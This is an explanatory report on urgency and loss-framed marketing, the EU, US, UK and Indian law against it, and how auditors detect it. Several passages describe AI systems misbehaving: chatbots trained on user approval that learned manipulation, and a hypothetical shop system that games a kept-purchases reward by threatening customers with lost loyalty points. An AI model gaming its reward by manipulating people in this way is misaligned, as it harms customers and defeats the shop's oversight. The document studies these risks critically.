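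Acemoglu and colleagues' result depends on how fast people learn, which probably varies a lot for marketing pressure. A false countdown stops working on a customer who has seen it restart. Regret over a hasty purchase may teach her less, because people tend to blame themselves for choices they regret. She may decide she is bad with money and never suspect the email. Learning protects customers least where they rarely buy again, as with mattresses or wedding dresses.

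### Counting what happens later

The returns example suggests rewarding the system for later results, such as kept purchases or renewed subscriptions. This would correct the worst errors, but differences in later results are harder to detect. Of the people who got the neutral message, 5% bought something, compared with 5.6% of those who got the urgent one. By the A/B test formula, the shop needs about 22,000 people per message to detect that difference. Kept purchases differ by less, at 4.75% for the neutral message and 4.48% for the urgent one, so the shop needs about 95,000 people per message. With 50,000 per message, it would almost certainly find that the urgent message increases purchases, but would have only about an even chance of finding that the message reduces kept purchases.

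Return rates also leave out people who regret a purchase but keep it. Suppose customers send back only 12% of the purchases prompted by the urgent message, which leaves about 99. The urgent message now produces more kept purchases than the neutral one, 99 to 95. But if 15 of those 99 buyers wish they had never ordered, compared with 5 of the 95, the neutral message still leaves more people content, 90 to 84. The shop would have to ask its customers to find this out.

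Williams and colleagues also note that some researchers expect manipulation to be worst in systems that optimise over long periods. When Williams and colleagues tried to train a chatbot over as many as ten steps, the training was too unstable to test this.

The system pushes up whatever number the shop rewards it for. If that number is kept purchases and the system also writes the emails about returns, it could learn to warn customers that they will lose their loyalty points if they send the shoes back. Kept purchases would rise, but some customers would be keeping shoes they didn't want, and the loss framing would have moved from the sale to the return. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping the returns emails out of the system's control. It can also survey a random sample of buyers a month after the sale and never train the system on their answers, so that the survey remains an independent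 check.

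## What the law forbids

The law in the EU, the United States and Britain limits how a shop may sell, and most of those limits are older than software that writes and targets its own messages. No general rule in any of the three requires a shop to consider customers' regret when it sets its software's goals.

The table shows the likely result under each law for three versions of the shoe shop's email, "Your 20% discount ends at midnight": a false countdown, a true offer framed as a loss, and a true offer targeted at a compulsive buyer.

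| Law | False countdown | True loss-framed offer | True offer aimed at a susceptible adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Unlawful in all circumstances | Usually lawful | Unlawful if it distorts a vulnerable group's choices in a way the shop could foresee |
| EU Digital Services Act | Mostly left to the directive | Mostly left to the directive | Unlawful on platforms if the profiling uses sensitive data |
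| EU AI Act | Unlawful only if significant harm is likely | Lawful | Unlawful only if significant harm is likely |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Unlawful in all circumstances | Usually lawful | Unlawful if the profiling uses sensitive data; otherwise a general test applies |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unlawful as deception | Lawful | Possibly unlawful as unfairness |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Unlawful in all circumstances | Usually lawful | Much as under the EU directive, with a wider idea of vulnerability |

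### Unfair selling in the EU

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers nearly everything a business does to sell to consumers. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that a product or offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. An authority has to prove that the deadline was false and that the business used it to hurry people, and a timer that restarts every night is good evidence of both. The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the claim or lost money.

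In May 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over the shop in its game Fortnite, partly because some items stayed on sale after their countdowns had ended. The authority also objected to the pressure that short deadlines, even real ones, put on children. Epic disagreed with the decision but stopped showing Dutch players under 18 any item on sale for less than 48 hours. European consumer authorities have also jointly accused the shopping sites Temu (in 2024) and Shein (in 2025) of using false purchase deadlines.

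A truthful loss-framed offer is much harder to challenge. The directive prohibits presenting accurate facts in a way that deceives, but an email that gives the correct price and deadline will rarely do that. It also prohibits aggressive selling through "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. An ordinary shop has little such power over a customer who can close the email.

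The remaining route is the directive's general test. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the care and honesty people can reasonably expect of a trader) and is likely to materially distort the behaviour of the average consumer. The EU's Court of Justice describes this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and lawyers long disagreed about whether such a consumer can have the biases that psychologists find in real people.

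The court answered in November 2024, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, which had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian competition authority had argued that presenting the two together framed the choice unfairly. The court accepted that a cognitive bias can impair an average consumer's decision, but held that an authority has to show the bias was likely to distort behaviour materially in the particular circumstances. That would be difficult for loss wording, because gain and loss versions of a message have been about equally persuasive on average. The average-consumer test isn't statistical and sets no percentage threshold, but a shop could still cite its own A/B tests if they showed no difference.

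The directive lets an authority judge the targeted offer by its effect on the average member of a vulnerable group instead of the average consumer. The group must be clearly identifiable and vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the shop must have been reasonably able to foresee the offer's effect on the group. The authority still has to show a lack of professional diligence and a material distortion of behaviour.

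In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission took a broader view of vulnerability online and gave examples similar to the case of the compulsive buyer. In one, a trader knows that a consumer has bought games of chance and sends her personalised offers for similar products to exploit her readiness to buy them. In another, a trader advertises to a teenager when data suggest that he is in a vulnerable mood. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and the trader in both examples knows about the weakness, while the shoe shop may know only that people with a certain pattern of orders respond well to deadlines.

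### Rules for platforms and their advertisements

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely. The ban applies to marketplaces and social networks, but not to a shop that sells its own shoes. It also excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Since the directive covers most of what businesses do to sell to consumers, Article 25 adds little on countdowns and discounts. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, was partly for a different deception, the sale of blue checkmarks that users could mistake for proof of identity.

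Article 26 is more useful against targeting. A platform must tell each user who is behind an advertisement and which main parameters determined who would see it. It may not show advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 28 also bans showing profiling-based advertisements to anyone the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor.

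An email from the shop falls outside these rules because no platform displays it. If the shop buys an advertisement on a social network, the network may not use a profile that identifies someone as having a compulsive buying disorder, but it may well be free to use a prediction, based on clicks, that she is likely to buy tonight. However, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data count as sensitive if they reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so a score that reliably picked out compulsive buyers could be health data. That argument would be harder to make about a weak score that mixes them with bargain hunters and shift workers.

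### The AI Act's threshold of significant harm

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Under both prohibitions, an authority must show that the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and that the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the first, it must also show that the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.

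Most marketing falls below the harm threshold. If an AI system invents a deadline and a shopper spends €64 on shoes she didn't need, the technique is deceptive but the harm is small. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines list factors such as how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. Financial and psychological harm both count, and harm that builds up over time can count too. If a compulsive buyer receives a well-timed email every few nights and ends up in serious debt, the harm could meet the threshold, although someone would have to show how much of the debt the emails caused.

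The person targeted would also have to fit the list of vulnerabilities if the authority relied on the second prohibition. A diagnosed disorder might count as a disability, and heavy debt as an economic situation. The Commission's example of the latter is an algorithm that aims predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in severe financial difficulty. Under the guidelines, loneliness does not count as a social situation, because anyone can experience it. Someone who stays up talking to a clingy companion app would therefore have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

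A truthful loss-framed offer sent to everyone is lawful under the Act. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves if they comply with other laws.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the substance of the directive would carry over, including the list of practices that are always unfair, so a false countdown would remain unlawful. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

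Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the most detailed commentary on the articles, notes that the wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but omits that article's exception for practices that consumer law already covers. A trader would break the rule if its interface was likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An authority wouldn't have to show that any consumer's behaviour had actually changed.

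A new part of Annex I would ban ten digital practices outright. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups as examples. Under the 2005 directive, an authority that challenges a false "Only 3 left" generally has to argue that it was likely to mislead the average consumer and affect her decision. Under the new list, the authority would only have to show that the practice fits the description. The Commission could add to the list without a new law from Parliament, which would help if software produced a form of pressure not already listed.

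A truthful loss-framed banner would probably be lawful unless an authority could show that it manipulated people or materially distorted their choices. The discount email might fall outside Article 10, which concerns interfaces, but the general rules on unfair selling would still cover it.

The new wording of Article 5(3) matters most for the targeted offer. It would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with disability, keep age and credulity, and add any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The directive already has similar words in its rules on aggressive selling, where the trader must be aware of the misfortune. Under the new text, an authority would also consider such circumstances when deciding from whose point of view to judge a practice. A compulsive buyer could then qualify as vulnerable because of her situation, without belonging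 to a traditional category such as the elderly.

Articles 12 and 13 deal with personalisation directly, but they are narrower:

- Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses special categories of data.
- Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling when they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

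Neither article would require a trader to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. If the shoe shop predicts from a woman's late-night orders that she will respond to a deadline, Article 12 would apply only if that prediction counts as sensitive data. Article 13 would matter if the shop also gave her a personalised price, but a prediction that is right about two-thirds of the time hardly amounts to reasonable certainty.

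The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the impact assessment's preferred option also included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but that Article 12 does not. The ban was omitted even though the Commission's memorandum describes the proposal as a response to a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". An authority could still challenge such advertising as an unfair practice, but it would have to prove the distortion and the lack of professional diligence in each case.

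The proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so an authority could challenge a companion chatbot that pressures people to stay without finding that anyone had bought something. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, including streaks and some AI interactions, but mostly requires companies to let users turn them off.

The proposal would also expose large companies to higher fines. In widespread cross-border cases, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities act together, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a retailer with sales of €500 million worldwide and €100 million in those countries, the Commission's maximum would be €30 million, while the national maximum could be as low as €4 million.

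### The dispute over the proposal

Much of the debate is over whether the EU needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, told the Commission before the proposal that existing law already addresses false urgency and manipulative design. Three retail associations make a similar argument in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). They cite their own 2024 study, which found the law on dark patterns largely fit for purpose. They also complain that compliant European shops would bear the costs while sellers outside the EU ignore the rules.

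Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the civil rights network European Digital Rights, accepts in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that existing law often prohibits deceptive design. But she says the practice has still spread because regulators have to make a complex legal case each time. If she is right, the blacklist would help even where it bans nothing new. However, the EU has clearly banned false countdowns since 2005, and Mathur and colleagues still found them on many shopping sites in 2019, so clear wording evidently isn't enough unless authorities check for violations.

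Consumer groups broadly support the plan. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), issued the day before the plan was published, the director of the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) named "low stock" warnings among the pressures that the law should limit. BEUC had asked for more in its checklist, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), including a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. Academics writing for the DSA Observatory (2026) proposed instead that exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability should itself be a breach of professional diligence, which would give authorities one less thing to prove about a targeted offer.

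People disagree more sharply about the vulnerability test. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to pressure, and that companies can infer these states and adapt to them. Requiring a circumstance to be grave enough to impair judgment may therefore exclude the most common cases, such as a tired parent shopping at midnight.

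CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, calls the definition vague and warns that companies might have to monitor users to find out who is addicted or in financial distress. This would conflict with the GDPR's principle that companies should collect no more data than they need. The concern is fair for a shop that keeps few records, but less persuasive for a company that already predicts who will respond to a message, since that company could test whether its predictions pick out people in trouble. The 2005 directive also already requires traders to foresee vulnerability.

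CCIA also points out that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider could prohibit reminders to turn on two-step login. Such reminders, like loss-framed health warnings, can help users even though they take the same form as exploitative messages.

Others think the proposal is too weak on advertising. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), argues that it does little to restrict the tracking and trading of personal data. He cites an investigation by his news site, netzpolitik.org, that found the advertising industry sorted people into categories such as "Moms who shop like crazy" and gambling addiction. Article 12 would probably stop an advertiser from using the gambling category, which looks like health data, but it might not cover the shopping one. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, agrees that the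 Commission treats personalised advertising, addictive design and unwanted emails too gently.

Domínguez de Olazábal is also disappointed by the off switch for addictive features, which she expects to repeat the experience of cookie banners. She says the Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to be able to opt in, though people who answer such consultations are not a random sample of the public.

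### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Federal law has no blacklist like the EU's, so the FTC has to show that each tactic is unfair or deceptive.

Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC must show a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A false countdown easily meets this test because its purpose is to affect when people buy. In its guides on deceptive pricing, the FTC also tells advertisers not to call an offer "limited" when it isn't. A true loss-framed offer is not deceptive unless it leaves out something important, such as a better offer that starts the next day.

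When a seller aims a message at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. This test helps when a claim misleads only children or seriously ill people, but not when the target is a compulsive buyer, who understands the email and knows that the deadline is real.

Her case would depend on unfairness, which Congress defined in 1994. The FTC must prove three things:

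- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

A small loss can count as substantial if many people suffer it, but emotional upset alone usually doesn't. The hardest question for a targeted offer is whether the customer could reasonably avoid the injury, since most people can delete an email. The FTC could answer that the seller picked this customer because she was unlikely to delete it, and its 1980 statement on unfairness mentions undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers". But its example is the promotion of fraudulent cures to people with cancer, which is far more extreme than a true discount on shoes. The FTC would also need evidence that the emails caused people to buy what they otherwise wouldn't have, and the shop could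 reply that other customers benefited from the same discount.

### Amazon Prime and the click-to-cancel rule

The largest American case about these designs relied mostly on a narrower law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which applies to subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. A seller must disclose the terms clearly before it takes payment details, get the customer's informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to cancel.

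The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, accusing it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon's staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Subscribers who wanted to cancel had to go through several pages with reminders of the benefits they would lose and offers to stay on different terms.

Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by taking people's payment details before it disclosed the terms. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, for which an estimated 35 million customers could be eligible. Amazon must also offer a clear button to decline Prime, and the FTC noted that the company could no longer label that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

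That label is confirmshaming, but the settlement doesn't make loss framing unlawful in general. A settlement sets no precedent for other companies, and this button was a problem largely because it didn't make clear that the customer was turning down a paid subscription.

The FTC had also tried to write broader rules. Its "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. An earlier draft would also have barred companies from presenting offers or reasons to stay unless the customer first agreed to hear them. That provision would have limited the pages that list what a subscriber stands to lose, but the FTC dropped it from the final version.

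A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect. The judges found that the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with an annual economic effect above $100 million. They did not decide that requiring easy cancellation was a bad idea or beyond the agency's powers. The FTC restarted the rulemaking process in early 2026. Without the rule, it can still use the 2010 law, as it did against Amazon, and many states have their own laws on automatic renewal.

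### Urgency claims in the United Kingdom

British law began as a copy of the EU directive, so the results for the three emails are similar. The unfair selling rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which took effect in April 2025, kept the ban on false time limits. They also widened the definition of vulnerability to include a person's circumstances as well as age, health and credulity. British law already has something close to what Article 5(3) would bring to the EU, apparently without the requirement that a circumstance be grave enough to impair judgment.

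The bigger change was in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Previously, it had to persuade the company to change or take it to court.

The old method could be slow, even though a seller can reword its website in minutes. In November 2022, for example, the CMA opened an investigation into the mattress seller Emma Sleep over its countdown timers, claims of high demand and advertised discounts. It told Emma in 2023 what it wanted changed, but the two sides failed to agree. The CMA began proceedings in the High Court in October 2024, almost two years after opening the investigation.

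Other companies settled sooner. In July 2024, Emma's rival Simba Sleep promised the CMA that its timers and discount claims would not mislead customers. The deals site Wowcher made similar promises about its timers and labels such as "Running out!". It also agreed to give about £4 million in credit to customers it had signed up to a paid membership through a pre-ticked box. In November 2025, the CMA opened its first investigations under the new powers, including one into whether time-limited sales at the furniture seller Wayfair ended when the company said they would.

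All these cases concern claims that may be false or confusing, not true messages aimed at people likely to be harmed by them.

### India's list of dark patterns

India names these tactics more explicitly than most countries do. In November 2023, its consumer protection authority issued guidelines that list 13 dark patterns, including false urgency, which covers invented deadlines and invented scarcity. The guidelines also prohibit confirmshaming, which includes using fear, shame, ridicule or guilt to push a user towards a purchase or subscription. An airline that labels a refusal of travel insurance "I will stay unsecured" would break the rule.

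India therefore restricts some emotional wording even when nothing in it is false. A true message that a discount ends at midnight still doesn't count as false urgency. It is less clear whether a warning about losing the discount creates enough fear to count as confirmshaming, but the ban seems aimed at how companies word the option to decline, as in the airline example.

### When nobody planned the effect

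Consumer law mostly doesn't require proof that a company meant to mislead, although some philosophers treat an influence as manipulation only if someone meant to hide it. Under the 2005 directive, courts must be able to stop an unfair practice without proof that the trader acted intentionally or negligently. In 2015, the Court of Justice considered the case of a Hungarian cable company that had given one customer the wrong end date for his billing period. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one person and the company hadn't meant to deceive him.

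If a language model invents a midnight deadline, the shop that sends it is responsible, even if no employee wrote or read the message. The shop is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the blacklist covers only deadlines used "in order to" get an immediate decision, and that software has no purposes. The shop uses the software to sell, and a false deadline can also be unlawful as an ordinary misleading claim. American law leads to the same result, since the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to establish deception.

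The AI Act prohibits "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but it can also cover techniques that a system learned by itself. It applies even if distorting people's behaviour is only the effect of a technique and not its objective, and even if nobody intended the harm. In its guidelines, the Commission explains that a system can count as manipulative if it picked up such techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback. This would cover the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval, provided that the harm was significant.

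A company's knowledge matters more when the FTC seeks penalties. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone. It can seek penalties for breaches of certain rules and statutes, including the 2010 subscription law, if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. Internal emails about confused customers therefore helped the FTC's case against Amazon.

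A company's knowledge also matters more in cases about targeting than in cases about false statements. An authority can prove that a deadline was false without showing what the shop knew about the reader. To challenge the targeted offer, it usually has to show that the shop knew about her weakness or could have foreseen it. The same question arose in RTM's case against his bookmaker. The "reasonable certainty" standard in the proposed Article 13 would give a company some reason not to look too closely at who its best customers are.

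A shop gets less protection from not checking its records when the legal test is whether it could have foreseen the harm. Suppose those records show that people who order after midnight return half of what they buy after a deadline email, but a tenth of what they buy after a neutral one. The shop could hardly argue that it could not have foreseen the problem, even if nobody had compared the two figures.

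## What auditors can detect from outside

Researchers and journalists can't see a shop's own records of sales and returns, and neither can a regulator until it demands them. They have to work from what reaches customers, and they may try to establish any of three things:

- A claim is false. The auditor checks the message against the facts.
- A message is loss-framed. She needs its exact wording and a written rule for classifying it.
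- The system chose loss framing because of who the person is. She needs to compare the message with what other people received.

Auditors often can't tell from the text alone whether a message lies or only pressures the reader. The coding rules in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of language models that trade with one another, classify artificial urgency as manipulation if the message contains no verifiably false claim. Coders leave claims about stock for a later stage because checking them requires outside data.

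| Method | What it takes in | False claim | Loss-framed message | Chosen because of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detectors | Pages and screenshots | Only with repeat visits | Yes, with errors | No |
| Advertising libraries | Ads on very large platforms | Sometimes, from the dates | Yes | Rarely |
| Test accounts | What invented customers receive | Yes, by checking later | Yes | Yes, with careful controls |
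| Donated data | What real people received | Sometimes | Yes | Suggestive evidence only |
| Scripted conversations | A chatbot's replies | Yes, if the facts are available | Yes | Yes, if only the profile changes |

### Detectors for pages and screenshots

Automated detectors read a page's text, code or appearance and label the dark patterns they find. Researchers usually score them by precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of dark patterns that the tool finds). The F1 score combines the two:

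F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Dark-pattern detectors do well on familiar phrases. According to *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024), a text classifier trained on phrases from Mathur and colleagues' crawl reached an F1 of 0.966. Shops tend to word their stock notices similarly, which probably helped. AidUI, an early tool that analyzes screenshots, scored 0.65 on a different test.

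*50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer screenshot tool called DPGuard. An image classifier sets aside screens that look clean, and the language model GPT-4o identifies the patterns on the rest. DPGuard scored an overall F1 of 0.73 on mobile screens and 0.50 on websites, though correct verdicts on about 3,000 clean screens inflate the mobile score. In the category that covers countdowns, shaming and scarcity, F1 was only 0.31 on mobile and 0.59 on websites. A single screenshot also can't show whether a countdown is false.

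*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes a crawler that detects dark patterns with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. It wrongly flagged pushy but legitimate pop-ups and missed patterns several clicks into a site.

A detector's precision falls when dark patterns are rare. Suppose a detector finds 88% of the shops that have one and wrongly flags 7% of the others. If 110 of 1,000 shops have a dark pattern, about the share in Mathur and colleagues' crawl, the detector flags 97 of those shops and 62 of the 890 without one. Nearly four in ten flagged shops have no dark pattern, so a regulator would need someone to check each case.

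Language-model agents can click through a site as a customer would. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, had an agent follow the steps for requesting one's own data from data brokers registered in California. On 100 sites that people had also examined, the agent's verdicts were 86.7% accurate, with 88% precision and 74% recall. Much of this performance came from worked examples in the agent's instructions, and accuracy was 70.8% when it had only a basic description of the task.

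The agent found 91% of cases where a site added unnecessary steps, but only 40.5% of cases where a site hid information. On another 356 sites, it completed 79% of the procedures. When it couldn't finish, the cause was often a browser failure or a site that blocked bots. If the sites it couldn't finish had as many dark patterns as the rest, it would have found about 58% of the total (0.79 × 0.74).

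The human judgments used as the standard for these scores are uncertain too. When two of the researchers' annotators first examined the same 20 sites, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.52. After they discussed their differences, their kappa was 0.74 on another 20 sites.

Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, is examining seven bookmakers with software built to spot manipulative design, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Poland's Consumer Watchdog Is Using AI to Hunt Dark Patterns*. That software may find a misleading button in a betting app, but reading screens could not show why a bookmaker sent particular offers to a customer like RTM. A crawler usually has no customer history, so it is shown what the company shows to people it has no data on.

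### Advertising libraries

Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep public libraries of the ads they show in the EU. An entry gives the ad's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Meta's library has included all ads shown in the EU since August 2023, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), an article on what the law means for online advertising.

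An auditor can detect a false deadline from the dates an ad ran. If an ad that says "ends at midnight tonight" ran unchanged for three weeks, it misled most of the people who saw it. An auditor can also count how many of a shop's ads use loss wording and check whether the shop aimed those ads at a different age group from its other ads.

The targeting criteria in an ad library show the audience the advertiser asked for, but not why the platform's software picked one member of that audience over another or what that person had been reading a moment earlier. The library also loses some of the most useful evidence, because when a platform removes an ad for being illegal or breaking its rules, the entry may no longer show the ad's content or who was behind it.

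Ad libraries omit many commercial messages because the Act counts a message as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. This excludes influencers' paid endorsements and shops' emails and app notifications. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes a use of notifications that is close to the practice auditors most need to see. An online shopping system chose whether to appeal to urgency, value, novelty or the example of other shoppers according to the customer's segment and past responses. Clicks rose by 12.5% and conversions by 8.3%.

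The *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), finds that the Act has so far not made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their ad systems from harming people.

### Test accounts

A test account, or sock puppet, is an invented customer. The auditor gives it an age, a search history or a set of interests and records the messages it receives. If two groups of accounts run at the same time and differ in only one characteristic, that characteristic probably explains any consistent difference between their messages.

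Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues used this method on TikTok in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026). They ran three pairs of accounts for ten days, each pair made up of one minor and one adult who shared an interest. Of the 7,095 videos they collected, 1,346 contained advertising. TikTok showed the minors few formal ads, and those ads did not match their interests, which is consistent with the ban on profiling minors. Influencers' promotions and brands' own videos did match, and their link to the minors' interests was five to eight times as strong as the link between formal ads and the adults' interests.

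That audit compared the subjects of ads, not their wording, and used only three pairs. The accounts were also new and had one interest each. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) calls accounts that follow fixed rules "flat" because their behaviour is predictable. It proposes having language models play detailed characters instead, so that an auditor can vary a character's age and see how the feed changes.

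Even a test account with a detailed persona has no transaction history. Sky Betting and Gaming built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, so a test account would have to gamble real money for months before it looked like RTM. Test accounts also create legal risks, because researchers often hide that the accounts are fake to keep the results realistic. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses how laws against fraud can hinder this kind of research.

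### An audit of 2,000 accounts

Suppose an auditor creates 2,000 accounts and picks 1,000 at random to signal financial stress. The auditor uses those accounts to search for payday loans and visit debt-advice pages, and uses the other 1,000 to make as many searches on neutral subjects. The auditor then opens the same shopping app with each account and records whether the first promotion is loss-framed. The first promotion is loss-framed for 360 of the accounts that signaled stress and 300 of the neutral ones.

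If the searches made no difference, the best estimate of the rate in both groups would be 660 out of 2,000, or 33%. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is then

√[0.33 × 0.67 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 0.021

The observed gap is 6 percentage points (36% − 30%), or about 2.85 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one in 230 audits. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

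This calculation assumes the accounts are independent, but timing can break that assumption. If the auditor ran the accounts in batches of 50, each with only one type of profile, and the app started a sale halfway through, accounts in the same batch would tend to get similar promotions. Even a correlation of 0.05 within batches would reduce z to about 1.5, and chance produces a gap that large about one time in eight. She can avoid most of this problem by running the accounts in pairs, one stressed and one neutral, at the same time.

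The mix of products is harder to deal with. The same totals could arise like this:

| First promotion | Stressed accounts | Loss-framed | Neutral accounts | Loss-framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 400 | 240 (60%) | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Everything else | 600 | 120 (20%) | 750 | 150 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |

In this version, accounts that searched for loans saw more loan ads, and lenders used loss framing more often than other advertisers, no matter who saw the ad. The searches therefore caused the gap, but nobody matched the wording to the person.

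Bidding can change which products people see advertised, even if no one intends to target people in difficulty. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) explains that some users cost more to reach because more advertisers want them, so an advertiser with a small budget tends to lose the auctions for those users. If lenders outbid shoe shops for people who search for loans, those people will see more of the lenders' ads.

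The auditor could compare loan ads only with other loan ads. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in wording, she would need about 1,000 loan ads in each group. Only a quarter of the neutral accounts saw a loan ad, so she would need about 4,000 neutral accounts.

She could also run her own loss-framed and gain-framed ads for the same product, with the same budget, audience and start time, and see whether the platform showed them to different kinds of people. Outside audits of ad delivery have found such differences in other fields. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), platforms were more likely to show ads for predatory colleges to Black users than to white users. Buying ads tests the platform's delivery, but it wouldn't reveal how a shop words its own emails.

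A clear result from the 2,000 accounts would show that signs of money trouble lead to more loss framing. Auditors still couldn't tell whether the software has a category for financial stress or responds directly to the pages visited. They also couldn't show harm, because the customers are invented and can't lose money or feel regret.

### Data from real users

Data donated by real users reflects personal histories that test accounts lack. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) collected ads from 132 active participants over three months. A browser extension recorded each ad and the targeting information Facebook gave for it. Human coders classified more than 32,000 of the ads, and participants reported what they disliked about some of the ads they had seen. One answer option was that the ad was pushy or made them anxious.

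For the median participant, 10% of ads were problematic, a category that included deceptive ads, clickbait and ads on sensitive subjects such as gambling. Some participants saw more than three times as many problematic ads. Older participants were especially likely to see deceptive ads and clickbait.

Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of the problematic ads. Even among ads that any American adult could have received, some groups saw more problematic ads than others. Ali and colleagues infer that Facebook's delivery software played a significant part in this difference. This is evidence that a skewed outcome need not start with the advertiser. But the study was observational, so it can't establish which of the participants' characteristics the software responded to.

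The extension recorded only what people saw on a computer. Panel members rarely saw the same ads (their 165,556 ad views covered 88,509 different ads, fewer than two views per ad on average), so researchers had to compare categories of ads instead of following one ad across many people.

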